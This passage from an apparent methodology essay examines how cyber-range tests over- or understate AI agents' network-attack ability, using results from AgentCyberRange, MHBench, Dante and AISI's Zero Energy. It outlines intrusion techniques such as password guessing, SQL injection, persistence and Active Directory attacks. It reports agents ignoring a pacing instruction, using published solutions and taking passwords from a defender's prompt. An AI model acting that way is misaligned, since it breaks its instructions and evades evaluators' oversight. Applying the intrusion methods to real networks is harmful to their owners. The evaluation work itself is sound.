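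A single planted path can also make reasonable behaviour look pointless. Singer and colleagues classified 47% to 90% of the simple agents' commands on two of their networks as irrelevant. A command counted as irrelevant if neither the tool nor the machine was part of the reference solution, and the researchers checked by hand for other solutions. Password guessing was one example. Yet on the 30-machine network, the Opus 4.6 attacker gained full control of the web servers by guessing a default password, after two known attacks had failed because the software was up to date. On a network with many accidental weaknesses, more of the "irrelevant" commands would have advanced the attack.

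### Flaws that nobody planted

Real software has flaws that designers don't know about, so a test built from it can contain routes that nobody planned. The other half of AgentCyberRange tests agents on 15 real web applications with 110 catalogued vulnerabilities. Agents found valid flaws that were not in the catalogue, some already public and others new. GPT-5.5 discovered a new one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI. The flaw lets an attacker write files outside the intended folder and perhaps take control of the service.

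These discoveries earned no points because the scoring program only credits reports that match the catalogued vulnerability in the task. This is sensible for comparing models on the same list, but the score understates what an agent could break into. Liu, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may miss valid alternative attacks, and they count the extra discoveries separately.

All the reported unplanned flaws came from the web applications, not the eight ranges. The ranges check whether the agent controls a machine, so an unplanned way into that machine could still earn credit. On a range scored by a fixed list of steps, an agent that took a shortcut might lose credit for the steps it skipped, unless someone reviewed the run or only full takeovers counted.

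### Changing the size of the network

To measure the effect of size alone, an evaluator would have to enlarge a network while keeping its weaknesses, layout and time limit comparable. Örsdemir, Santos and colleagues (2026) came close to this in a simulation in *When Do Decision Models Help LLM-Driven Network Discovery?*, but only for the mapping that precedes an attack. An agent had ten minutes to find the open ports (the points where a machine accepts connections) in networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 machines.

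| Machines | Open ports found, one machine at a time | Open ports found, scanning in batches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 52.2% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.4% | 100% |

The figures are for a frontier model whose speed and error rates Örsdemir and colleagues assumed rather than measured. A small model that they had measured on a test network of 30 machines showed the same pattern. It found nothing in the largest network when it scanned machine by machine, and 91.6% when it scanned in batches. Scanning one by one failed because it took too long and because the growing record of results outgrew the model's memory.

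A network's size alone therefore need not stop an agent from mapping it, as long as the agent leaves the repetitive work to a scanner. A 20-machine range may not show the difference between an agent that does this and one that doesn't, because both would probably finish. But batch scanning is easy to detect, and the simulation had no defender to notice it. Its decoys only delayed the agent, by keeping a scan waiting for up to five minutes. On the ten-machine network, the decoy delayed the batch-scanning frontier model in all 20 runs, but the model still found every port.

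Tests of complete attacks suggest that large networks are harder. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 one hour on each of eight undefended MHBench networks. It captured every flag in the four small and medium networks, but only 8 of 25 in a star-shaped one, and it did not finish the 30-machine network. The larger networks also had different layouts, so size alone may not explain the results. Because the time limit was the same for every network, the results also don't show whether Opus 4.6 was unable to finish or just too slow.

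A network with many machines can also take less work to attack than its size suggests. The same attack worked on all ten interchangeable web servers in the 30-machine network. In MHBench's largest network, Incalmo emptied all 48 target databases in 54 minutes by repeating the same few steps. Adding copies of a machine makes an attack longer but not much harder to work out, which favors software because it can repeat steps without tiring.

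Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made a more varied comparison, using two practice labs of the same difficulty class from Hack The Box, a training company. Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags on the two-machine lab in 77 minutes, but its best result on the 15-machine lab was 8 of 27 flags in more than eight hours. Size doesn't explain the whole gap, because technical faults cut short eight of the model's ten attempts on the larger lab.

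### How many real networks have a route

Whether a planted path makes a range result too high or too low for real networks depends on two numbers: how many networks in the target class have a route at all, and how many routes those networks offer. Take a model that completes any given route 30% of the time after gaining a foothold, and leave defenders aside. If a share $s$ of the networks have a route, and each of these has $k$ independent routes that the model has time to try, its success rate is

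$$s \times (1 - 0.7^k).$$

If each network has at most one route, the model's success rate can't exceed the 30% measured on the range. If every network that has a route has three, the model would succeed in 66% of those networks, and the range would understate its overall success rate if more than 46% of all networks had a route. With ten routes, that threshold falls to 31%. These figures assume that the model's chances on each route are independent, which may overstate the value of extra routes. If every route requires a skill the model lacks, adding routes doesn't help.

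Public data on these two numbers is scarce. Singer and colleagues write that they had to rely on public sources, including reports of known attacks, because companies treat the details of their networks as sensitive. One of those attacks was the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit agency. The intruders got into two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months, found passwords in plain text on one of them, and used these to take data from 48 databases. That route existed because of a delayed update and carelessly stored passwords, not because anyone had designed it.

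Breach reports show what real routes look like but not how common they are, because they cover only networks where an intruder succeeded. A range modelled on famous breaches has the same bias. Records of penetration tests would be better evidence if they included failed attempts, although a failed test doesn't prove that no route existed. To estimate how many routes a network has, testers would also have to keep looking after finding one that worked.

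## Networks without users, records or change

People working on Equifax's network left behind the weaknesses that led intruders to its databases. A newly built range has no such history unless its designers invent one, and nobody works on it while the agent attacks. Some of what is missing would help an intruder, and some would get in the way. The table shows whether each omission makes a range result too high or too low as an estimate of the success rate in the field.

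| Present on a network in daily use | Effect on an intruder | Leaving it out makes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who fall for deception | Helps | Too low |
| Open sessions and reused passwords | Helps | Too low |
| Wikis, tickets and scripts | Helps an intruder who reads them | Too low |
| Ordinary traffic | Hides the attack | Too low, if there are defenders |
| Employees who report problems | Hinders | Too high |
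| Accounts that lock after wrong guesses | Hinders | Too high |
| Restarts, updates and password changes | Can end the intruder's access | Too high |
| Access left by an earlier intruder | Helps | Too low |

The sizes of these effects are much harder to work out than their directions. Ghanem suspected that realistic copies of working networks are rare because the people with the skills to build them are busy defending the real ones. Keeping a copy up to date also takes time that they would rather spend on security.

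### Nobody to deceive

AISI left people out of its ranges on purpose. Its cyber team had cut back on studies of phishing (deceptive messages that get people to open a file or give away a password). Ghanem thought there was already good evidence of the danger, and that the team could learn more elsewhere. But separate studies of phishing and network attacks don't show what an agent could do by combining them. An agent stuck halfway through The Last Ones has to find a technical way forward, whereas in a company it could write to an administrator from a colleague's account and ask for access. AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues' benchmark with 113 decoys, doesn't test phishing or other social engineering either.

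Designers can add simulated users to a test network. *ACTING* (2026) describes a training platform whose simulated users respond to deception according to a profile, such as a basic or an advanced computer user. This works for training, but if the designers decide how easily each type of user falls for a message, the agent's measured success rate partly reflects their decision. To estimate the success rate against real organizations, they would have to base the profiles on studies of real employees.

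Users can also help an intruder without being deceived, just by doing their work. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, tested an agent on Game of Active Directory, a public practice network with simulated user activity. An intruder who listens in can intercept the users' connections and misuse them, which is a common way to get a first foothold in an Active Directory network. The simulated activity typically came every five minutes, and Happe and Cito let each command run for ten minutes so that an agent that was listening would catch it. In a real office, the useful connection might come once a day, so the simulated schedule probably made the agent's task easier.

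The agent took over at least one account in each of six two-hour runs. It used o1 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that are now long out of date. All six runs included the simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many accounts the agent would have taken over without those users.

The range in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* simulates more of a working day. Its simulated users exchange emails, open files and use remote desktops on a schedule, and a simulated administrator occasionally logs in to machines and runs commands. An administrator's login is the kind of event an intruder waits for. However, the study compared defenders, and its attacker was a conventional program that picks from a list of actions. None of these projects ran the same AI attacker on the same network with and without users, so they don't show how much the absence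 of users matters.

Such a comparison would also need realistic users. *PHASE* (2025), a paper on simulating human activity, cites a survey in which realistic traffic was a priority in only about 8% of cyber ranges. The paper adds that the human-like behaviour assumed in two well-known simulators, CybORG and Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, has not been checked against real data.

Ordinary traffic matters only if someone is watching the network. Suppose analysts have time to look into 20 alerts a day, and an attack raises two. On an otherwise empty network, they will look into both. If ordinary work raises another 198 alerts and the analysts choose at random, they have only a 19% chance of looking into at least one of the two. Real analysts don't choose at random, but they still can't look into every alert. Leaving out the traffic therefore makes no difference to a score on The Last Ones, where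 nobody is watching. But it makes the defender's job too easy when evaluators add a defender to an empty network, as they probably did in the experiments with AI defenders.

Employees can also give an intruder away, because they notice when something stops working. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could keep their access to a machine without disturbing its legitimate work. The agents disrupted that work in 19% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the model and its software. In a company, some of these disruptions would have led employees to call the IT department.

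### Records that an agent has to read

Companies describe how their networks work in wikis, support tickets and administrators' routine scripts. An intruder can use these records to locate valuable systems, and sometimes finds a password in them. Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring the value of such records when they ran their eight ranges with three amounts of information. At the lowest level, the agent received only the entry point. At the next, it also received a map of the internal network. At the highest, it also received details of specific weaknesses, such as known vulnerabilities, faulty settings or the places where passwords had leaked. The table shows the average share of tasks solved over three runs.

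| Model | Entry point only | With map | With map and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

The map made almost no difference. If each run had 41 tasks, as the published percentages suggest, GPT-5.5 solved one more task across three runs with the map than without it. Opus 4.7 did worse with the map, but its runs were also shorter, averaging 70 minutes instead of 92, so it may have given up earlier. Liu and colleagues explain that the agents still had to work out which machine to attack and how to reach it. A map might help more on a network of thousands of machines, where finding the right section is a large part of the work.

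The details about weaknesses helped all six models. GPT-5.5 gained almost 14 percentage points over its score with the map, and Opus 4.7 nearly tripled its score. But these details resemble a security consultant's report more than a company wiki, because they were correct, relevant and included in the agent's instructions. Real records are scattered and partly out of date, and an intruder first has to break into the systems that hold them. An ordinary wiki would probably have helped less, unless it contained working passwords.

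No agent completed the range with the company wiki, where the agents had to find the information themselves. They took over the wiki's server but did not use the information in the wiki. To do that, they needed to recover a login from the server, log in to the wiki as a reader, and find the password for the code repository in its pages.

GPT-5.5 did better on another range. It found an administrator's login in a database on a machine it had taken over, opened a tunnel into the next section of the network, and used the login there. The Opus 4.6 attacker that faced an AI defender had also picked up a new password from a record of the defender's commands. Agents can use a password they come across, but on the wiki they had to suspect that one might be hidden in ordinary text and keep reading until they found it.

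Leaving out the records therefore understates an agent's ability only if the agent would have read them. The error may have been small for the models in this test, but it could grow quickly, because software should be better than people at reading thousands of dull pages. An evaluator could measure the error by running the same range with an empty wiki, a full wiki that contains the password, and a full wiki that doesn't.

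### Access that does not last

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call a range static if it changes only in response to what the main participant does. On a static range, a password that works on Monday still works on Tuesday, and a program the agent left running is still running. On a real network, the owner of the account may have changed the password overnight, or an update may have restarted the machine and removed the flaw the intruder used.

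How much this matters depends on how long the attack takes. Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance each day of losing access to a machine it needs. The chance of still having access after $t$ days is

$$0.95^t.$$

At a rate of change of 5% a day, 99% remains unchanged after four hours, 60% after ten days and 21% after thirty. The 5% is invented, but the pattern holds for any steady rate of change. Opus 4.6 took 11 machines on the undefended enterprise range in about four hours, so ordinary change would hardly have affected it. It ignored an instruction to move to no more than two new machines a day. An intruder who followed that instruction would need ten days to take 20 machines. Going slowly lowers the risk of detection but gives the network more time to change.

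Losing access once doesn't have to end the attack, because the intruder can use the original weakness again if it is still there. The intruder can also set up a second way in. If the two fail independently, the chance of still having at least one after ten days rises from 60% to 84%.

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents can prepare for such changes. In each of 203 tasks, the agent started with limited access to an already compromised machine and had to set up lasting access using the machine's own features. The evaluators then withdrew the original login and, depending on the task, restarted services, stopped programs or rebooted the machine. The agents knew the goal but not which tests would follow. They had three attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once.

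When all models used the same basic software, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, at 42.4%, and the lowest was 27.6%. Most failures came before anything had been restarted. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a valid configuration in 74.9% of the tasks, got the system to accept it in 56.2%, and had working access in 48.3%. After all the disruptions, it still had access in 44.8%. It thus kept access in about 93% of the tasks where it had first gained it, and the other four models did so in between 92% and 97%. The final success rates are slightly lower than the rates of surviving access because some agents had damaged the machine's legitimate services.

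Restarts seem to be a small obstacle for an agent that has prepared for them properly, but these agents had been told to make their access last. An agent on a static range has no reason to do so, and might lose all its access at the first restart if someone moved it to a real network without changing its instructions. Keeping access to several machines at once was harder. The best model succeeded in 29.2% of 65 further tasks that involved more than one machine.

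Some machines in AgentCyberRange restart periodically during the attack, so an agent needs a way back in. Liu and colleagues list this skill for only one of their eight ranges, which also tests five other techniques, including evading defences. They did not run that range without restarts, so nobody knows how much the restarts lowered scores on it. The scoring also softens the restarts' effect, because a machine counts as taken once the agent's marker is detected there, even if the agent later loses access. The loss lowers the agent's score only if it needed that machine to reach others.

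Some changes to a network come from the intruder's own mistakes. Happe and Cito give the example of password guessing, where one guess may be right while a nearly identical one is wrong and brings the account closer to being locked. If designers switch off account locking to keep a range running, wrong guesses no longer have that consequence. Happe and Cito also point out that some attacks work only some of the time and can crash the target, which blocks every route through that machine until someone repairs it.

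Locked accounts may matter more than restarts for current agents, because some of them guess at logins so often. Limits on repeated logins had already helped keep Opus 4.6 out of the military range.

### What an earlier attacker left behind

A test network can also change between runs if the evaluators don't restore it completely. When Sperisen and colleagues tested AI agents on hacking puzzles, they saw one model use progress that another model had made earlier, which saved time and money. They treat this as a danger for real organisations that have not fully cleaned up after an attack or have repaired only some of their systems.

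In a test, the same behaviour inflates the result. Suppose one agent completes the first 15 of 32 steps and leaves its stolen passwords and tunnels in place. If the next agent finds them, it may need to complete only the remaining 17 steps, but an evaluator who looks only at the end result would credit it with all 32. Models tested later would have an advantage, which could look like progress between generations. Evaluators can prevent this by restoring every machine to its original state before each run. They can also check the record of a run for passwords that the agent used but did not obtain through its own work.

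A perfectly restored range can instead understate an agent's ability. Some real networks contain access left by earlier intruders, and an agent that is good at finding it would do better there than on a clean copy. To measure that ability, designers would have to plant the same remains of an old attack for every model.

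## Faults, tools and budgets that hold agents back

Even on a perfectly restored range, an agent can fail because of the test set-up rather than its own limits. For example, a connection can drop, a program can hang, or the budget can run out. Such false failures make the score understate what the agent can do.

### Ten attempts at Dante

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested agents on Dante, a 15-machine Hack The Box lab. The agents connected through a VPN, an encrypted connection over the internet, and had about eight hours per session. In eight of the ten attempts that Claude Opus 4.5 made on its own, the VPN disconnected or a tool hung, which cut the attempt short with at most one of the 27 flags captured.

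| Model | Set-up | Best result, out of 27 flags |
|---|---|---|
| alias2-mini | Team of agents | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Single agent | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agent with helpers | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single agent | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent with helpers | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Team of agents | 19, of which 14 verified |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concluded that the choice of model matters most. They are probably right that Opus 4.6 is better, but the faults make it hard to tell by how much. A model's best result depends on how many of its runs worked. If a model has a 20% chance of capturing 14 flags in any working run, it has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten working runs, but only a 36% chance in two.

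When real intruders lose a connection, they reconnect and carry on, whereas these runs ended. The researchers also had little chance of finding out what had gone wrong inside the lab, because Hack The Box doesn't let customers inspect the machines or collect their logs.

### An improvised connection

On the 30-machine MHBench network, Opus 4.6 overlooked a netcat listener, a service that waits for someone to connect. Netcat is a simple program for sending data between machines. This listener was the only way to reach the management database, which led to the other nine databases.

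It is debatable whether this was a false failure. In a company, the databases would normally serve an application, and an intruder who had taken over its server could read the database's address, and often a password, in the application's settings. An improvised listener would not be listed there. Still, a thorough scan should have revealed it, though the agent had only 60 minutes. An evaluator could learn more by replacing the listener with an ordinary database connection in one set of runs and extending the session in another.

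### Missing tools and lost notes

An agent with only a command line can't operate a graphical program, but it can sometimes write a substitute. When an AI defender blocked Opus 4.6 on the military range, Opus wrote Python scripts to guess passwords through a remote-access gateway, though it never found a valid one. In one AgentCyberRange run, GPT-5.5 failed to take over a server with a standard attack toolkit. Liu and colleagues report that it succeeded in another run by writing its own attack. Writing a substitute uses tokens and time, so a missing tool may appear in the results as an exhausted budget.

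Evaluators often cut off the internet as well. AISI did so on Zero Energy, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. This keeps the agent from attacking outsiders or looking up solutions, but it also prevents the agent from downloading a tool or reading a manual, as a real intruder could. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a puzzle in which the agent could not get a file it needed. The file opened normally in a web browser, so the virtual machine was probably at fault.

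Long runs can also exceed the agent's memory. In sessions of more than eight hours, the software that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used replaced older parts of the record with summaries, which left out passwords and scan results. The agent then scanned the same machines again and repeated attacks it had already completed. Saving the findings for each machine in a separate file reduced the problem but did not solve it. Losing a password this way is a real failure of the agent, which includes both the model and its tools, but it does not show what the same model could do with better notes.

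### When the budget runs out

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published evidence that the token budgets commonly used in hacking tests were too small. They found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's puzzles only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If $s_0$ is the success rate at a budget $B_0$ and $g$ is the gain per doubling, then the rate at a larger budget $B$ is roughly

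$$s(B) = s_0 + g \log_2 (B/B_0).$$

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings of the token budget, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If that rate held, the model would reach about 35% with 100 million tokens but would need roughly 650 million to reach 50%. The rate can't hold indefinitely, because success can't exceed 100%.

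McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on The Last Ones, and three were still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens, as the first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview had been. The oldest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving at a low level, probably because it lacked the ability to go further, and a larger budget would do little for such a model.

Small token budgets limit agents most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a skilled person 20 hours, which suggests that an agent would need tens of millions of tokens. This fits AISI's finding that no model finished on less than 30 million.

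The budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI used its puzzles to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a leading model can complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An institute that kept the small budget to keep results comparable would have underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

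AgentCyberRange limits a run's steps and time instead of its tokens. The best-performing models were not short of tokens in the usual sense. GPT-5.5 used about 37 million per run and Claude Opus 4.7 about 40 million. Time may have been the tighter limit for some other models. GLM-5.1's runs averaged 111 minutes and Kimi-2.6's 104, so many probably reached the two-hour limit. A time limit also makes scores depend on how quickly the model's provider responds, which has nothing to do with skill. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer budgets might raise the scores.

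Irregular has proposed judging whether a budget is large enough by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is so small that almost every attempt fails, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that fail anyway. An intruder who wanted to save money would set the budget near the point where cost per success is lowest. For AISI's puzzles, runs limited to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average. At a success rate of 30%, each success would cost about $33, which would deter few criminals.

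Many cheap runs can't always replace one expensive run. Ten runs of 10 million tokens each on The Last Ones would cost about as much as one full run, but they would probably all fail.

### What better tools or a partner add

Better software can greatly improve an agent's results. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 reached a goal in about twelve times as many MHBench networks as without it. Other reported gains are smaller. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI in which changes to the scaffold improved leading models' results on a software repair test by as much as 20%. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an experiment that improved an agent's hacking ability by more than 40% without increasing the computing budget.

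More elaborate software doesn't always help, though. On Dante, Opus 4.6 captured the same number of verified flags whether it worked alone, with helpers or in a team. Because the gains range from none to twelvefold, evaluators can't correct a score by adding a standard amount for better tools.

There is much less evidence about human partners. Help Net Security reported that AISI thought a person steering the agent could improve the results on Zero Energy, but AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments, the agent sometimes paused for instructions, and the operator typed "continue". This took no expertise, but without it the agent might have waited until its time ran out.

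The closest measurement of an expert partner's value is the AgentCyberRange test in which details of the weaknesses raised every model's score. An expert could supply similar information, but would first have to find the weaknesses and would make mistakes. Unlike a fixed set of hints, though, the expert could correct the agent during the attack. To measure a partner's value, evaluators would have to compare an agent alone, a person alone and the two together on the same range.

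### When the model refuses

A model can also stop because it considers the task harmful. Liu and colleagues excluded the 12 runs in which Opus 4.7 refused to continue, but they could have counted them as failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 20 runs and refuses to continue in five more. Its success rate is 15% if the evaluator excludes the refusals and 12% (3 of 25) if they count as failures.

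The 15% is closer to what the model can do, while the 12% is closer to what someone would achieve by asking the public version once. A determined intruder could rephrase the request, start again or switch to a model that refuses less often. But the 15% leaves out the refusals, which assumes that those runs would have gone about as well as the others. That may be wrong if the model refuses mainly on certain ranges, or only after it has gained enough control to do damage.

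AISI avoided refusals on Zero Energy by testing the models with their safeguards disabled. Evaluators without that access may face many refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that leading models often refused even network defenders. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for defenders it has vetted. A refusal by the public version can therefore understate what someone with access to a more permissive version could do, even though it is a real obstacle for users without that access.

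### Routes that earn no credit

Agents found unplanned flaws in AgentCyberRange's web applications but earned no points for them. The benchmark's check for SQL injection flaws, which let an outsider send commands to a database, shows why designers accept this. The scoring program first checks whether the agent's attack can read a random string hidden in the database, then compares the web address the agent attacked with the one in the reference solution.

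The second check distinguishes between flaws of the same type, which matters when each is a separate task. But it gives no credit to an agent that reads the same data through a different address. This is a false failure when estimating the real-world success rate, because it doesn't matter to an intruder which flaw gives access to the database.

A scoring program can also give too much credit. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examines a benchmark in which agents must trigger known flaws in software, and checks how often an accepted solution triggers a flaw other than the intended one. Counting such a solution overstates the agent's ability to reproduce the flaw it was given, but the solution still shows that the agent can break the software.

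### Faults that help the agent

Some faults in a test help the agent. The team of Opus 4.6 agents that captured 19 flags on Dante had found published solutions online. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reviewed the run and disallowed five of the flags. Without that review, a team would have seemed able to capture five more flags than a single agent.

The corrected count of 14 is also approximate. It is too high if the published solutions gave the agents access to machines that made other flags easier to reach, and too low if the agents would have captured some of the five without help. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues later reduced the problem by forbidding such searches in the instructions. Cutting off the internet would have been more reliable, but would also have removed legitimate help.

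In another experiment, the attacker and the AI defender shared a management machine. The attacker found administrator passwords for the whole network in the defender's instructions and used them to get around the defences. The researchers then gave each agent a separate machine. On Zero Energy, a fault in the router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

### Telling false failures from real ones

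Scores alone don't reveal these problems, so evaluators have to read the transcripts, which record the agent's commands and their results. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations. Some of these failures are real, because the agent used a working tool incorrectly.

Because transcripts are long, evaluators often search them with software first. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents on several benchmarks, researchers used language models to look for particular behaviour and checked a sample of the findings by hand. They found a serious flaw in the software around one agent only after they had finished testing that agent.

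*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports a test in which agents attempted 79 hacking puzzles ten times each. The researchers searched the failed attempts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found signs of a technical fault in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of another's, although both attempted the same puzzles.

If both models had succeeded in half of their attempts, excluding the flagged failures would raise one score to 62.5% and the other to 53.5%, creating a nine-point gap between equal models. That could be a fair correction, but a timeout may also mean that the agent chose a command that took too long. A reviewer can often check by running the same command on a fresh copy of the machine. If it works there, the original failure was probably false.

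On Dante, excluding the eight broken runs raises Opus 4.5's single-agent average from at most 2.4 flags to at least four. The best of the ten runs captured eight flags, the broken runs captured at most one each, and the remaining run can't have captured more than eight.

Reviewers should examine successful runs as carefully as failed ones, because looking for faults only in the failures can raise the score but never lower it. If an agent solves a range in three of ten runs and a reviewer excludes two broken failures, the score rises from 30% to 37.5%. If one of the three successes relied on a published solution and is then counted as a failure, the score falls to 25%.

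Evaluators often repeat a broken run instead of excluding it. The CyberGym researchers repeated attempts that an outside server had interrupted, but kept those in which the agent had failed. McFadyen and colleagues repeated any run in which a single response from the model took longer than 90 minutes. Repeating broken runs seems fair unless faults are more common in some kinds of run than others, in which case both repeating and excluding them can distort the result.

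Suppose an agent would solve a range in 30 of 100 runs if nothing ever broke. Runs that would succeed take 10 hours, runs that would fail take 20, and each hour there is a 5% chance that the connection breaks and ends the run. About 60% of the successes ($0.95^{10}$) and 36% of the failures ($0.95^{20}$) finish, leaving 18 successes and 25 failures. Excluding the broken runs therefore gives a success rate of 42%, compared with the true 30%. Repeating every broken run until it finishes also gives 42%, because the shorter, successful runs are still more likely to finish.

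The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the agent gives up on failing runs after five hours, 54 of the 70 failed runs finish, and the success rate excluding broken runs is only 25%.

Evaluators can avoid this bias by regularly saving the state of the range and the agent, and resuming a broken run from the last saved point. If that isn't possible, they can calculate the success rate twice, counting broken runs first as failures and then as successes. In the example with 20-hour failures, this gives success rates of 18% and 75%, which are far apart because more than half of the runs broke. Mathur reports that on Zero Energy, an infrastructure problem interrupted only one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs and the model succeeded in the other 11, which gives rates of 92% and 100%.

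## A hardened network with no planted path

AISI's Zero Energy range is much better defended than The Last Ones and has no planted route to the goal. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that two OpenAI models had found their own way through it.

### The network and the goal

Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design.

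Help Net Security gives the fullest description of the network. It has three Active Directory forests, which are self-contained systems of accounts and permissions, for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, which helps keep their passwords off ordinary computers. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, so an intruder can't easily alter it or listen in. Unlike those in The Last Ones, the machines also run endpoint protection, software that automatically detects or blocks malicious activity.

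Each agent started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. The agent could connect to the network but had no account there. Its only instruction was to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain. A hash is a scrambled form of a password. Windows often accepts this type of hash in place of the password, so whoever has it can take control of the domain's Windows machines.

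AISI could not be sure that a path existed, because nobody had planted one. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete route to the goal. That suggests the route was not obvious, but reviewing a design is much less thorough than attacking the finished network and can't reveal mistakes made while building it.

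### Twelve out of twelve

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in every run. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every run that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The intervals in the table are calculated the same way as those for The Last Ones.

| Model | Full solves | True rates compatible with the result (95%) | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
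| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | | |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. If GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run counts as a failure, the lower end of its interval falls to about 62%.

The difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is much clearer than the differences between models on The Last Ones. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, and its true success rate were the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's, the chance that twelve successes and three failures would be divided so that GPT-5.6 Sol had all the failures and GPT-6.2 Astra had all the successes would be only 1 in 455.

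These calculations apply only to repeated runs on this network because, as with The Last Ones, all the runs tested a single network. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all hardened networks, the result would be compatible with these models finding a route in as few as 2.5% of them.

Many news reports, including *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), led with the fastest run. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took about three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The fastest time helps a security team estimate how quickly it might have to react, but it is a poor guide to a typical attack.

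Both Astra models have a 100% solve rate, so that measure can no longer show which is better. The newer model's median run was 2.8 times as fast and cost about 60% less. Some of the speed difference may come from OpenAI's servers rather than the model's skill.

The token budget mattered here too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, the larger budget in its puzzle tests, at least half of the twelve runs would have counted as failures.

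### Research during the attack

AISI reports that, besides applying known attacks, the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. Their work drew on cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of greater ability to solve problems independently.

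Part of the novelty may come from the range. An agent has little reason to do research when the designers have planted a weakness that it can exploit with a known method. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy even though it had the same reason to do research, so the change can't be due to the range alone.

Irregular has also tested GPT-6 Astra without planted weaknesses. In its FrontierCyber tests, a model receives a security objective for current, off-the-shelf software or hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These lower scores are consistent with its perfect record on Zero Energy because FrontierCyber covers many different targets. An agent in a network may also be able to go around a machine it can't break into, which is harder when a single product is the whole target.

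AISI said that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models' hacking ability. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the condition about new strategies. The agents had only a goal and developed new techniques to reach it. It is less certain that they attacked a hardened target "from start to finish", because some of the network's protections were off and a fault let the agents skip the opening stage.

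### Which way each difference pushes the result

The table lists the known differences between the test and an attack on a real company's network, and whether each raises or lowers the success rate. The comparison is with companies that take security seriously, since Zero Energy was meant to resemble one.

| Condition in the test | What a real intruder might meet | Pushes the result |
|---|---|---|
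| No security team, human or AI | People or programs that respond to alerts | Up |
| Credential Guard switched off | Better protection of login secrets | Up |
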